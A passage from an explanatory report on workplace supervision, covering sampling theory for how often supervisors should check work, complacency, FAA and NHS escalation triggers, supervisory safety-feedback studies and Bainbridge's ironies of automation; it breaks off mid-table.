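The case for close supervision is strongest for new staff. *A systematic review of the effects of residency training on patient outcomes* identifies the start of the academic year, when many doctors are new, as one of the most promising times to improve patients' results. In a study of one anaesthesia department, *Primary anesthesia provider characteristics and risk factors for intraoperative medication errors*, medication errors occurred in about 0.1% of operations, but the risk was much higher when a supervised intern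 or resident managed the case than when an attending anaesthetist did. Supervision apparently didn't make up for inexperience, although supervisors may also be more likely to report a trainee's mistake than their own.

Experienced people can also need close supervision if the task is new to them or a mistake would do serious harm before anyone could correct it. For example, an experienced controller may need it when using a rare runway layout, but the supervisor can step back once the layout is familiar.

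A supervisor can often protect the patient without taking the decision away from the trainee. On a hospital round, for example, the attending physician could ask the intern what to do, wait for an answer, and only then agree or object. The intern practises deciding, and the attending physician still checks the decision before the patient is treated. In a control tower there may be no time to wait. If a trainee clears a truck to cross in front of a landing plane, the supervisor has to speak immediately, so trainees should first practise such decisions in a simulator.

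## How often should a supervisor look?

A supervisor who stops watching an experienced controller still has to decide when to check on them again. Each check takes time that somebody else may need, but a problem can grow between checks. Engineers have studied this trade-off since the 1950s, mostly in experiments on how people watch instruments.

### Watching a panel of dials

A person can look at only one place at a time, so anyone monitoring several instruments has to keep switching between them. Senders (1964), in *The Human Operator as a Monitor and Controller of Multidegree of Freedom Systems*, built a theory of monitoring on this limit. In the theory, the faster an instrument changes, the more often a person needs to look at it.

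The exact number comes from a theorem in signal processing. To reconstruct a varying signal from separate readings, you need at least two readings per cycle of its fastest component, whose frequency is the signal's bandwidth. A supervisor therefore needs to look every second at a pointer whose fastest swing back and forth takes two seconds, but only every 30 seconds if that swing takes a minute.

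Senders, Elkind and colleagues (1966), in *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers*, also worked out how much of a person's time the dials take. For each dial, they multiplied the number of looks per second by the length of each look, then added up the results. A dial that needs a 0.4-second look every second takes 40% of the person's time, so one person could not keep up with three such dials.

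Few supervisors need to reconstruct everything that happened between looks, though. Senders and colleagues point out that most observers only want to know whether a reading is within acceptable limits. The observer should look again once the chance of a reading outside those limits passes a threshold, which depends on how burdensome looking is and how serious such a reading would be. A slow-moving dial close to its limit may therefore need a look sooner than a fast-moving one in the middle of its range.

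Sheridan (1970), in *On How Often the Supervisor Should Sample*, asked how long a supervisor who resets the controls after each look should wait before the next one. The method estimates the value of a look in advance from what the supervisor would do after each possible reading. A look has no value if no reading would change what the supervisor does.

### A simple rule for the interval

A much simpler rule, which is only illustrative, shows how the costs trade off. Suppose a worker's problems arise at random, at a rate of r per hour. Each problem costs c per hour until the supervisor sees it, and each look costs k. If the supervisor looks every T hours, a problem waits T/2 hours on average, so:

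- Cost of looking, per hour = k/T
- Cost of delay, per hour = rcT/2
- Total cost, per hour = k/T + rcT/2

A longer interval lowers the first cost and raises the second. The total is lowest when its slope, −k/T² + rc/2, is zero, which gives:

Best interval = √(2k/(rc))

Suppose a supervisor's time is worth $1 a minute, so a two-minute look costs $2. Each worker has a problem once every ten hours on average, and it costs $160 an hour until the supervisor sees it. The best interval between looks at each worker is √(4 ÷ 16), or half an hour. With ten workers, the supervisor spends 40 minutes of each hour looking.

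If a worker's problem rate quadruples, the best interval between looks halves to 15 minutes. If this happens with only two of the ten workers, the supervisor spends 48 minutes of each hour looking, which is just about manageable, but with all ten it would take an impossible 80 minutes.

Weighing an injury against a supervisor's time is uncomfortable, but anyone who chooses how often to look has made a similar judgment, perhaps without noticing. In this example, looking every 30 minutes makes sense only if an hour's delay is about as bad as losing 160 minutes of the supervisor's time.

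The interval doesn't have to be exact. If the best interval is 30 minutes, looking every 45 minutes raises the total cost by only 8%, and looking every 15 minutes or every hour raises it by 25%. An interval four times too short or too long more than doubles the cost.

### Sharing out too little time

A supervisor often has a fixed amount of time for looking and has to divide it between workers. One extra look per hour at a worker reduces the cost of delay by roughly rcT²/2. If every look takes equally long, the supervisor should move looks from workers for whom this figure is lower to workers for whom it is higher, until it is the same for everyone. Each worker's interval T should therefore be inversely proportional to the square root of rc.

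A supervisor should therefore look twice as often at a worker whose problems are four times as frequent or four times as serious. The table shows what happens when the problem rate quadruples for two of the ten workers and the supervisor has only 40 minutes an hour, enough for 20 looks.

| How the supervisor divides the looks | Interval for the two workers | Interval for the other eight | Cost of delay per hour |
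|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | 30 minutes | 30 minutes | $64.00 |
| In proportion to the problem rate | 12 minutes | 48 minutes | $64.00 |
| In proportion to its square root | 18 minutes | 36 minutes | $57.60 |

Giving the two workers four times as many looks as the others is no better than looking at everyone equally often, because the other eight wait so long between looks. Supervisors can easily make this mistake when one part of the team is visibly in trouble. The gain from the best division of looks is only 10% here, but it grows as workers differ more.

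The supervisor also has to deal with the problems, which the rule ignores. Suppose each one takes ten minutes to sort out. Normally the ten workers have one problem an hour between them, so the supervisor spends 40 minutes looking and ten minutes helping. If the rate quadruples for everyone, helping takes 40 minutes and leaves time for only ten looks. The supervisor now sees each worker once an hour, when the best interval has fallen to 15 minutes. (Workers may also have to queue for help, which makes the delays longer still.)

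### Looks that miss the problem

So far, every look has found whatever was wrong. If each look finds a problem with probability p, independently of earlier looks, the average delay is:

Average delay = T × (1/p − 1/2)

When p is 1, the average delay is half the interval, as before. When p falls to 0.5, it triples to one and a half intervals. With a look every 30 minutes, a problem would go unnoticed for 45 minutes on average instead of 15.

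A supervisor in a hurry can easily increase the delay in finding problems by shortening each look to fit more in. Suppose a supervisor finds 50% of problems in a two-minute look and 90% in a three-minute look. With 40 minutes an hour for supervision, they can give each of ten workers a short look every 30 minutes or a long one every 45. On average, a problem goes unnoticed for 45 minutes with short looks and 27.5 minutes with long ones.

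Looking more often helps only if a later look could catch what an earlier one missed. A supervisor with an electrical background may fail to recognise a mechanical fault at every visit. In that case, detecting the fault requires a different person or a better display.

### Where the rule breaks down

The rule assumes that harm builds up steadily, but a problem may do no harm for ten minutes and then cause an accident. If looks are more than ten minutes apart, each one can catch only the problems that began in the previous ten minutes, so each added look is worth as much as the one before. If a look is worth the effort, the supervisor should keep adding looks until they are ten minutes apart. If it isn't, the supervisor shouldn't look at all. An interval in between, such as 30 minutes, is never the best choice. In practice the time before an accident varies, which weakens this conclusion.

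If a mistake gives ten minutes' warning and each look takes two minutes, one supervisor could fully protect only five workers. Nobody can count on an occasional look to catch a mistake like the one at LaGuardia, which left only about 20 seconds to respond. A check before the instruction is given, an automatic barrier, or someone who watches continuously and can act immediately would be more reliable.

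Looking can also disturb the work. If a visit interrupts a nurse who is measuring out a drug, it takes up the nurse's time and may cause a mistake. These losses are likely to be greater at busy times, when the supervisor's own time is also likely to be more valuable. If the total loss from each look quadruples along with the problem rate, the best interval between looks stays the same, but the harm from finding problems late still quadruples. It is therefore worth reducing the loss from each look, for instance by giving the supervisor a display that shows the work without interrupting it.

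People may also behave differently when they expect a visit. A crew that knows the supervisor comes every half hour could do the second gas test only when a visit is due. Completely random visits would prevent this but double the average delay from 15 to 30 minutes, because more problems begin during the long gaps. Choosing each gap uniformly at random between 20 and 40 minutes makes visits much harder to predict than a fixed schedule does, and raises the average delay only to about 15 minutes 35 seconds.

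Problems may not be independent either. If a new procedure causes the same mistake everywhere, the supervisor can find it by looking at any one worker. A supervisor who spreads visits to the ten workers evenly over half an hour checks someone every three minutes, and so would see a shared problem after about a minute and a half on average. This helps only if the supervisor realises that the others may have it too. Fixing the problem would take longer, because at ten minutes per worker, the last of the ten would wait an hour and a half for help.

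Supervisors rarely know the problem rate. A moderate error matters little, because an estimate four times too high or too low changes the interval only by a factor of two. But a quiet period is weaker evidence of a low rate than it seems. If a worker has had no problems in ten hours, the true rate could still be 0.3 an hour, three times the rate in the example, because at that rate one ten-hour period in 20 would pass without a problem. A supervisor who looks less often after a quiet period will also take longer to notice if the rate rises.

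An equipment fault in the 1966 research showed how a person can stop checking an instrument that doesn't change. Of six dials, the one meant to move fastest had no signal, and nobody had told the person watching. She looked at it 20 times in the first minute, 12 times in the second and not at all in the tenth, according to Senders and colleagues. This was sensible if the dial had nothing to show, but if a sensor had stuck, she would have stopped looking at the one instrument that needed attention.

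### Do people look at the right times?

People follow the theory fairly closely, but they tend to look at slow instruments too often and fast ones not often enough. In the main 1966 experiment, students watched six dials and pressed a switch when a pointer crossed a limit. After about ten hours of practice, a camera filmed their eyes. Equipment trouble left only three usable recordings.

In theory, the number of looks per second should rise by 2 for each extra cycle per second of bandwidth. The actual increase was 1.34, after Senders and colleagues corrected for repeated looks at the same dial, which they couldn't tell apart on film. The fastest dial had 16 times the bandwidth of the slowest but got only 3.7 times as many looks. One of their explanations is that people forget a slow dial's last reading and look again.

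A square-root rule would give the fastest dial four times as many looks as the slowest, which is surprisingly close to the observed ratio. The match may be a coincidence, because the dials in between got fewer looks than the rule implies and, unlike in the task the rule is meant for, a missed crossing did not get worse the longer it went unseen.

Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter repeated the experiment with 86 students and a modern eye tracker in *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited* (2018). They found a slope between 0.61 and 0.68, but they did not count repeated looks at the same dial. Applying the 1966 correction to their results would raise the slope to about 1.4, almost the same as in the original experiment.

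The students caught only about half of the crossings. They did worst on the slowest dial, catching 31%, even though they looked at it far more often than the theory requires. Looking often therefore did not guarantee that they looked at the right moment.

Eisma and colleagues found that participants were two to three times as likely to be looking at a dial when its pointer was near the limit as when it was 45 degrees away, so they were not simply following a timetable. Layout also affected where they looked. The fastest dial got 4.3 times as many looks as the slowest when the fast dials were in the middle of the panel, but only 1.7 times as many when they were at the edges. If a few centimetres on a panel make that much difference, a supervisor may well neglect a distant part of a refinery even if it has the most problems.

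People seem to know where to look partly because they can see movement out of the corner of their eye. Eisma, Bakay and de Winter (2023), in *Expectancy or Salience*, had 33 students do the task with and without a display that hid every dial except the one they were looking at. Hiding the other dials cut the slope from 0.47 to 0.095, and the students caught 31% of crossings instead of 47%. They learned a little about which dials were fast during each one-minute trial, but far too little to make up for the loss. They might have learned much more with hours of practice on one layout.

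This matters for supervisors who can see only one job at a time. A senior doctor standing in an emergency department may notice a commotion two beds away. A supervisor who opens patient records one by one has no such cue and must rely on knowing which patients are most likely to get worse. Alerts about changes could partly make up for not being able to see the other patients.

People also seem reluctant to leave long gaps between looks. Sheridan and Rouse (1972), in *Supervisory sampling and control*, compared people's choices with the best possible strategy in a task that involved predicting a randomly varying signal. People tended to avoid long intervals even when those were best. This fits the extra looks at slow dials, which do little harm when there is time to spare but otherwise take time away from something that needs more attention.

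None of these experiments involved supervising people. The dial-watchers had one task and chose where to look several times in a few seconds, while a ward supervisor might choose where to go next every ten minutes, between other jobs. The experiments are better evidence of which mistakes to expect than of how large they will be. Sheridan and Hennessy concluded in 1984 that no single or simple model of supervisory control was yet appropriate.

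### When is a supervisor complacent?

After an accident, investigators may call a supervisor complacent for missing something important. The psychologist Neville Moray argued for a stricter test, which compares how often the supervisor looked with how often they should have looked. Even ideal monitoring misses some failures, so a missed failure doesn't prove complacency.

Suppose a supervisor looks every 30 minutes, which is the best interval for most of the problems in their area, but a rarer kind of problem causes an accident after ten minutes. The supervisor will miss two-thirds of these rarer problems without doing anything wrong. An investigator who sees only the accident can't tell this supervisor from one who hardly ever looks.

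A long interval doesn't prove complacency either. The supervisor with 20 minutes left for looking could see each worker only once an hour, a quarter as often as the rule recommends, despite being busy the whole time. Aerossurance's *Complacency* quotes a similar point from Moray and Inagaki, who warned in 2000 that calling an operator complacent blames them for what may be a fault in the system's design.

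But it is hard to say how often someone should have looked. SKYbrary, an online aviation safety library, reports the criticism that nobody can establish defective monitoring without defining the best rate, which is very difficult to do rigorously. An investigator can still judge a supervisor without a precise figure, because the total cost changes little around the best interval. Looking only once a shift is probably evidence of complacency if the supervisor had time to look more often, but looking every 45 minutes instead of every 30 is not.

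How often a supervisor should look can also depend on the model used to calculate it. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculated the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation with one automated task, and found that the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. Under the square-root rule, automation that fails a tenth as often needs only about a third as many looks. Checking reliable automation less often could therefore be sensible under the square-root rule but complacent under the paper's model. When the researchers applied their model to earlier data, people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it less efficiently.

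By Moray's standard, the evidence suggests but doesn't establish that the supervisor at Washington's National Airport checked the traffic too rarely. He missed that several helicopters were flying at once, which a supervisor who checked at a reasonable rate should probably have noticed. But the investigators had no record of how often he checked, and he may have looked at the traffic without taking it in. A recommendation to look more often would help only if he had checked too rarely.

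## How can an organisation adjust supervision as pressure rises?

A supervisor with no time left can't check work more often, even when they should, so the organisation has to give the supervisor more time or the team less work. On the busy evening in the emergency department, checking every decision would take 72 minutes of the senior doctor's time each hour, but the doctor has only 35 because treating patients takes up the rest.

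### More supervision or less work

The quickest response is to free the supervisor from other tasks. If the senior doctor stops treating patients, the 35 minutes become 60, enough to check ten of the twelve decisions. But the senior doctor's own patients then have to wait or go to the juniors, whose extra decisions also need checking. Paperwork is easier to drop. In its *Document Change Proposal/Briefing Sheet* (2011), the FAA accepted an NTSB recommendation that controllers not do administrative tasks, such as counting traffic, while they have moving aircraft to handle.

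A second supervisor could cover all the checking, but only if they are close enough. A consultant on the next ward might arrive in five minutes, while one on call at home might take forty. They also need a briefing, usually from the person who is already busiest.

Narrowing the span of control usually requires a second supervisor. If a senior doctor covers two juniors instead of four, someone else has to cover the other two. Limits on span therefore work best when managers build them into the roster. Under the FAA's *Chapter 2. Administration of Facilities*, a supervisor at an en route centre normally covers one area of airspace. With approval, a supervisor can cover two at once, but only with a direct line of sight to both, and only during night staffing or at other times the approval specifies.

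A supervisor can start concentrating on the riskiest work immediately, without extra staff. Health & Safety Handbook's *How much supervision is enough supervision?* suggests prioritising hazardous jobs, new equipment, remote sites, tiring shifts and inexperienced workers. This works as long as the supervisor can tell which decisions are risky and there aren't too many risky ones to check. In the emergency department, seven decisions an hour would still go unchecked.

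If the supervisor has already dropped all other tasks, no extra help can arrive in time, and checking just the risky decisions takes the whole hour, the organisation can only reduce the work. If the department sees ten patients an hour instead of twelve, a senior doctor who does nothing else can check every decision. The department then has to send the other two patients elsewhere or make sure they can wait safely. Similarly, a plant can pause a start-up and air traffic managers can hold planes on the ground, but planes already in the air still have to land.

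Reducing the work can also be the fastest response. In the control room example, a large fault pushes the backlog to 32 items, just past the point where the team starts to fall behind. If the team immediately turns away one new item in five, it recovers. If it waits two minutes, it has to turn away almost three in five. A colleague who arrives after ten minutes is too late, because by then the team has stopped resolving anything.

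### Four triggers

An organisation also needs a way to decide when to adjust supervision. It can base the decision on measured load, unusual conditions, the worker's experience or a request for help.

American air traffic control has a well-developed trigger based on load. Under the FAA's *Section 9. Monitor Alert Parameter*, a computer system compares the number of aircraft expected in each sector with a threshold based on a workload model. Traffic managers, who don't direct the aircraft, should look 1.5 to 2.5 hours ahead. When an alert is red, they must warn the sector's staff and recommend a response. They can lower the threshold during a storm or an equipment failure, when the same number of aircraft takes more work. If a sector has an alert at the same time every day, the facility has to look for a lasting solution, such as redrawing the sector or spreading the traffic.

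An earlier edition of the FAA rules advised acting about an hour before an overload, mainly when it was likely to last more than five minutes. Air traffic managers can plan this far ahead because they know about most flights in advance. An emergency department can only estimate arrivals over the next two hours from past evenings.

Unusual conditions can justify closer supervision even when the load is low. For example, the FAA doesn't let a tower combine the local controller's position with a different kind of position while the tower is having planes line up on the runway and wait for permission to take off. At other times, the tower may combine them only when traffic is "significantly reduced". It is easy to recognise when planes are being told to line up and wait, but the supervisor has to decide how much of a reduction in traffic is significant.

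A plant start-up is easier to prepare for because managers choose when it happens. The decision to start is the threshold for adding staff, and the plant manager has time to bring in an extra operator and a supervisor who knows the unit. At Texas City, the start-up continued without either. A stronger rule would name the person who must pause the start-up if either is missing.

Supervision can also be adjusted for experience, but more slowly, because experience changes over months. An FAA controller must normally have been certified in an area for six months before serving as controller-in-charge there. American training programmes for doctors use three levels of supervision: direct, with a senior doctor present; indirect, with a senior doctor immediately available; and oversight, with a senior doctor reviewing the care afterwards. Senior doctors decide when a trainee is ready for less supervision.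 HSE points employers to a diagram for matching supervision to the risk of the job and the person's competence. The risk matters because even a capable trainee will sometimes meet an unfamiliar illness.

Relying on workers to ask for help requires no measurement and uses what they know about the case. It fails if a worker doesn't recognise the problem or decides to cope alone, as the controller at Washington did when a helicopter left. Hospitals can reduce this risk with mandatory-call criteria, which list the situations in which a junior doctor has to call a senior one. A hypothetical list might include sending home a patient with chest pain, moving anyone to intensive care, and a patient getting worse after treatment. The senior doctor reviews the case before the junior's decision takes effect.

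The criteria have to fit the time available. If three of the twelve decisions meet them, the calls take 18 of the senior doctor's 35 minutes. If eight do, the calls take 48 minutes, so the department needs a second senior doctor or fewer patients.

### Pressure levels in English hospitals

English hospitals rate operational pressure on a national four-level scale called OPEL. Under NHS England's *Integrated operational pressures escalation levels (OPEL) framework 2024 to 2026*, each hospital with a major emergency department calculates a score out of 100 from ten measures. The measures include ambulance delays, bed occupancy and the share of emergency patients who have been in the department for more than 12 hours. NHS England's *Appendix F* (2024) sets out what the hospital should do at each level.

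| Level | Score | Assessment at least every | Who acts | Examples of what changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–15 | 24 hours | Site operations team | Staff monitor waiting times and direct patients with minor problems to other services |
| 2 | Over 15, up to 40 | 24 hours | Site operations team, with the deputy chief operating officer informed | Staff review patients stuck in the emergency department an hour after referral to a specialty |
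| 3 | Over 40, up to 70 | 4 hours | A deputy chosen by the chief operating officer joins the site operations team | Staff rank waiting patients by risk and consider extra ward rounds |
| 4 | Over 70 | 2 hours | Chief operating officer, on site | The hospital stops non-essential services and low-priority meetings and training, and reviews planned operations |

At level 4, the hospital mostly reduces other work, which frees clinical staff for urgent patients. Stopping training helps that day but could leave staff less experienced in later emergencies.

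None of the ten measures counts staff, so if one of two senior doctors goes home ill, supervision halves but the score stays the same until the queue grows. A hospital that wants to protect supervision needs a separate trigger, such as the number of junior doctors for each senior doctor who is free to help.

The scale also stops at level 4. Scores of 71 and 100 both count as level 4, so a hospital can get worse without reaching a new threshold. NHS England's *Appendix K OPEL 2024 to 2026 escalation algorithms* (2024) calls for a review if a hospital stays at level 4 for more than 48 hours. But according to *Hospitals*, a written answer to Parliament by the health minister Smyth (2026), NHS England does not centrally record everything that hospitals do beyond level 4. This makes it harder to learn which measures work.

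### Triggers that fire too late

A score can lag behind the situation even when staff calculate it correctly. One of the hospital measures is the average time ambulances have taken to hand over their patients since midnight. Suppose three ambulances arrive each hour until 4 pm, and each takes 20 minutes to hand over. For the next two hours, six arrive each hour, and each takes 60 minutes. At 6 pm the average since midnight is only 28 minutes, less than half the current delay. An average over the last hour would show the problem much sooner, but would also fluctuate more.

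If a hospital can't update a measure, NHS England tells it to resubmit the last known figure. This is better than leaving a blank, which could make the pressure look lower than it is, but an old figure will also understate the pressure when it is rising.

Asking the supervisor to judge the load has a different weakness, because the supervisor may not notice how heavy it is, as happened at Washington. It is safer for somebody away from the front line to watch the load, as air traffic managers and hospital site operations teams do, or for a display to count it automatically.

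Workers are probably also less willing to ask for help when the supervisor looks busy. A junior doctor may not want to interrupt a colleague who is treating a very sick patient, or to seem unable to cope. If so, juniors will ask for help less often just when they need it more, and the supervisor may wrongly assume they are coping. A hospital could check by comparing juniors' calls per patient on busy and quiet evenings. If they call less often on busy evenings, the senior doctor should go and ask them about their patients.

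### Avoiding repeated switching

An alert that depends on a single threshold can switch on and off repeatedly when the load is close to that threshold. *A New Approach to Monitoring and Alerting Congestion in Airspace Sectors* (Gilbo, Smith and McKinney, 2014) describes this problem in the FAA's system. If the forecast exceeded the threshold for even one minute, the system put the whole 15-minute period on alert. The forecast changed every minute, so one or two flights could make the alert appear, disappear and reappear.

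Gilbo and colleagues proposed starting an alert only after several overloaded minutes and ending it only after several normal minutes in a row. The existing rule produced 783 alerts. Requiring three overloaded minutes to start an alert and three normal ones to end it cut the number to 518, and requiring eight overloaded minutes to start cut it to 135. Requiring eight normal minutes instead of three to end an alert made almost no difference, perhaps because most overloads were more than eight minutes apart. They expected their rules to reduce flickering, but they counted alerts rather than how often an alert changed between updates.

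Waiting longer before starting an alert is risky because even a short overload can be dangerous. The control room team collapsed in less than three minutes, so an alert that started after eight minutes would have come too late. Gilbo and colleagues suggested showing short overloads in a different colour instead of hiding them.

It is usually safer to add help quickly and remove it slowly. Suppose a tower counts its aircraft every five minutes and over an hour gets 8, 11, 9, 12, 10, 11, 9, 11, 10, 8, 7 and 6. If it splits two combined positions between two controllers at 11 aircraft or more and recombines them at 10 or fewer, it makes eight changes. If it waits until there are 7 or fewer to recombine them, it makes only two. The second controller then works for 45 minutes instead of 20, but at three minutes per handover, the tower spends six minutes on handovers instead of 24.

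People can also miss important information each time supervision changes. The FAA (2019) expects controllers to get a complete briefing when they take over a position, and a rushed briefing could leave out the most important aircraft. The gap between the thresholds for increasing and reducing supervision should therefore be wider than the usual variation in traffic, so that routine variation doesn't trigger repeated changes.

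The lower threshold also has to allow for the way extra help reduces each person's workload. In this example, the tower counts the aircraft at both positions together. If it counted each controller's aircraft separately, 12 aircraft split evenly between two people would be 6 each, and a rule to combine the positions at 7 would immediately give one controller all 12 again.

Hospitals can keep a level's measures in place after their score falls, to give the measures time to work. Otherwise, a hospital might call off extra help because that help had lowered the score.

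Mathematics offers only limited guidance on where to set the thresholds. *Optimal Switching On and Off the Entire Service Capacity* (2013) studies queues in which a manager switches all the servers on or off together. One simple rule is to switch them on when the queue reaches a certain length and off when it is empty, but even the best such rule isn't always the cheapest option. If servers are added and removed one at a time, no optimal rule is known for more than two servers, according to the paper. Managers will have to base thresholds on their own records and adjust them.

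### Fixed minimums or discretion?

The best argument for a fixed minimum is that people under pressure are poor judges of when to make an exception. Combining two positions immediately frees a member of staff and usually does no harm, so even a conscientious supervisor could gradually start doing it more often. A fixed minimum prevents this and still protects the team when the supervisor has lost track of the traffic. An inspector can also use the roster to check that the minimum was met.

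The best argument for discretion is that the need for supervision varies more than a rule can anticipate. In Öztürk's simulation, incursions were about three times as likely in the hours chosen for extra supervision as in an average hour. A tower that has to keep a dedicated supervisor on duty through a quiet night may have nobody to spare for a storm the next morning. Supervisors also know things that no rule contains, such as whether tonight's controller has just returned from a long illness.

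People need training to use discretion well, though. The FAA told the NTSB in 2017 that it had taught controllers to identify and manage threats and errors. But none of the controllers at the Washington tower received that training in 2017 or knew the term for it, according to Wilson. The tower's supervisor also had no tool for assessing the risk.

Fixed rules can also loosen over time. In *Consolidating Control Functions* (2006), the FAA told airports that handle both tower and radar work to keep the two separate as far as possible, except in an emergency or unforeseen circumstances. On night shifts, they could combine everything for short breaks when traffic was "very light". Under the current rule, airports must ensure as far as possible that they do not "normally" combine the two outside night shifts. At night, they may combine everything for breaks "when traffic permits". The current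 rule is stricter in other ways, because airports now need written procedures and must report combined working outside night shifts.

The FAA requires at least two fully certified people on a midnight shift "unless no such personnel are available". The minimum therefore may not apply during a staff shortage, which is one of the situations it should protect against.

The FAA's *Watch Supervision Assignments* (2025) combined the two approaches. Towers and radar centres must have a dedicated supervisor "to the maximum extent possible", and their managers must tell a more senior manager about every period without one. This gives managers a reason to avoid such periods and shows which facilities have the most. But if a facility is short of staff every day, its reports could become a routine that nobody acts on.

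The 2025 notice generally exempted night shifts. The LaGuardia collision in March 2026 happened at 11:37 pm, within the hours the FAA uses to define a night shift. By then the notice had expired and its main requirement was part of the permanent rules. Those rules also require another qualified person to take over if a supervisor becomes too busy to supervise, but with two people on duty, there may be nobody to do so.

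Supervisors still have influence whichever approach the organisation takes. In *A Multilevel Model of Safety Climate*, Zohar and Luria (2005) found meaningful differences between work groups in the same organisation and attributed them to supervisors' discretion in applying formal procedures. For example, two crews can have the same rule requiring a second gas test, but only one supervisor insists on it.

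A reasonable compromise is to fix minimum levels of supervision for a few conditions that are dangerous and easy to recognise, such as a start-up or a plane waiting on the runway. Supervisors could decide the rest, provided they record any reduction. The accidents support this arrangement, but they don't show how it would compare with stricter rules or more discretion.

### Changing what supervisors talk about

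An organisation may also be able to improve supervision without adding hours. Zohar and Luria (2003), in *The Use of Supervisory Practices as Leverage to Improve Safety Behavior*, tried this with 49 supervisors and 556 workers at an oil refinery and two food plants. Workers regularly filled in a short form saying whether they had dealt with their supervisor in the previous two hours and what any exchange was about. Every two weeks for three months, supervisors learned what share of these exchanges were about safety. Their managers told them how they compared with other supervisors and set a goal for the next two weeks.

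Researchers also visited twice a week to record unsafe behaviour, such as not wearing protective gear. They kept visiting for four months after the feedback ended.

| Workplace | Exchanges that concerned safety, before | Exchanges that concerned safety, at the end of follow-up | Unsafe behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refinery, refining | 35% | 70% | Fell from 20% to almost none |
| Refinery, canning and distribution | 25% | 65% | Fell from 30% to almost none, with cleaning up spills slower to improve |
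| Bakery and pasta plant | 54% | 68% | Fell from 16% to almost none |
| Dairy plant | 15% | Almost 50% | Fell to about 30% |

Talking about safety doesn't have to take much extra time, since 44% of all exchanges already covered two subjects. A supervisor who asks when the pump will be ready can also ask about the gas test.

None of the three companies had a control group, so something else could have caused part of the improvement. For example, a multinational with a strong interest in safety had recently taken over the bakery. Workers may also have behaved better when they saw the observers. Zohar and Luria report strong correlations between what supervisors discussed and what workers did, but any two things that change steadily over the same months will be correlated.

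The measure has a weakness, because a supervisor can raise the score without discussing safety more often. A supervisor who has 20 exchanges, three of them about safety, scores 15%. The score would rise to 50% if the supervisor discussed safety in seven more of those exchanges, but also if the supervisor dropped 14 of the 17 others.

An earlier study by Zohar, which Zohar and Luria summarise, is stronger evidence because it had 18 control groups. In the 18 groups whose supervisors received feedback, the share of exchanges about safety rose from 9% to 58% and minor injuries fell significantly, while the control groups did not change. Zohar and Polachek (2014), in *Discourse-Based Intervention for Modifying Supervisory Communication as Leverage for Safety Climate*, later used a randomised design and gave each supervisor only two feedback sessions.

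Feedback may help least when the safe method is slow. At the dairy, workers were supposed to close the doors between areas, which meant stopping a cart or forklift twice at every door. At the end of the study, they were still propping doors open about 40% of the time, more than the plant's average for unsafe behaviour. Zohar and Luria thought the extra time and effort explained the difference. If so, supervisors will find it hardest to change the shortcuts that save the most time, which busy teams have the most reason to take.

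## Why is automation hard to supervise both when busy and when idle?

An organisation that can't find another supervisor can automate some of the work instead. This frees people's time, but somebody still has to watch the machine and take over when it fails. That is hard on quiet nights because faults almost never happen, and on busy nights because other tasks compete for that person's attention.

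### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper mostly about chemical plants and similar processes, gives the best-known explanation of the problem. Bainbridge starts from the observation that designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the rest to operators. Operators usually end up watching the automatic controls and taking over in abnormal conditions.

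Operators who mostly watch automatic controls lose the skills they need to take over. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new temperature with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to keep correcting. Physical skills fade without practice, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may handle the process like a beginner. When a reading swings, that operator can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or the last adjustment was clumsy.

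Knowledge also fades, because people remember best what they use often. Operators learn how a plant behaves by trying things and seeing the results. Bainbridge reported a concern that the first automated plants relied on skills their operators had learned under manual control, and that the next generation of operators would never have learned those skills.

Even a skilled operator can lack an up-to-date picture of the process. People who control a plant by hand keep track of what it is doing and what they intend to do next, and some have come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build up this picture. An operator who has only been watching may have to act within seconds without having that picture.

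Operators need more skill than usual when they take over from automation, because something is probably wrong with the plant and the usual actions may not work. Yet they have had less practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most operator training, because their operators get the least practice at work.

The argument is weaker where stopping a process is simple and cheap, because the automation can stop it and nobody needs much skill. But somebody has to keep flying an aircraft that is already in the air. Organisations can also replace the lost practice with simulator training or, as Bainbridge suggested, a short period of manual control each shift. She supported the argument mainly with examples and earlier studies, and didn't show how large the risk is.

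People don't always notice faults quickly even when they control a system by hand. *Is Something Wrong?*, a review of research on detecting failures, describes a 1967 experiment in which Miller and Elkind had people do a tracking task and changed how the system responded to their controls. The time participants took to notice the change varied widely, especially when the response became stronger or reversed direction.

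### Watching when little happens

People get worse at detecting rare signals the longer they watch for them, a decline called the vigilance decrement. Citing experiments by Mackworth, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens. That limit matters more for someone who only watches, like the supervisor in the Washington tower, than for controllers with traffic to handle.

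Bainbridge proposed using an alarm system to detect rare faults, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm system fails. Making operators write down readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. Suppose a tank has a slowly growing leak, and an automatic valve opens by two percentage points an hour to keep the level steady. If the valve starts half open, the level stays normal for 25 hours and then begins to fall. An operator checking the level every half hour would see a normal reading about 50 times before the fall. Bainbridge recommended that automatic controls also monitor for unusual movements, such as a valve that keeps opening, and that they fail obviously instead of gradually.

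Psychologists disagree about why people get worse at watching. Young and Stanton proposed in *Attention and automation* that a person's attentional capacity shrinks when a task demands little. In an invented example, an operator normally has 100 units of attention and an emergency needs 80. If the operator's capacity has shrunk to 50 during a quiet night, the emergency will overload them, even though they could manage it on a normal afternoon. Their related paper, *Malleable attentional resources theory*, considers what this would mean for vehicle design.

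A rival explanation is that watching is hard work and gradually uses up a limited supply of attention. In one driving-simulator experiment, people spent 40 minutes watching for hazards that could make a partly automated car fail. They missed more hazards as time passed, did worse when the watching was more demanding, and reported high workload and stress. These results fit the rival explanation better, but such a demanding task is a poor test of what happens when demand is low.

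People may also notice something odd and decide that it is nothing. Suppose a flicker on a display is 20 times as likely when there is a fault as when there isn't. If the chance of a fault was one in ten before the flicker, it is now about 69%. If the chance was one in a thousand, it is now only about 2%, and ignoring the flicker is often reasonable. A watcher who has learned that faults are rare will report fewer of them, even if their eyesight and attention are as good as ever. Researchers can test for this by counting false alarms, which should also fall if people have only become less willing to report.

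The explanations lead to different remedies:

| Explanation | Expected effect of making the watching harder | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity shrinks when demand is low | People do better, up to a point | Give the watcher more to do |
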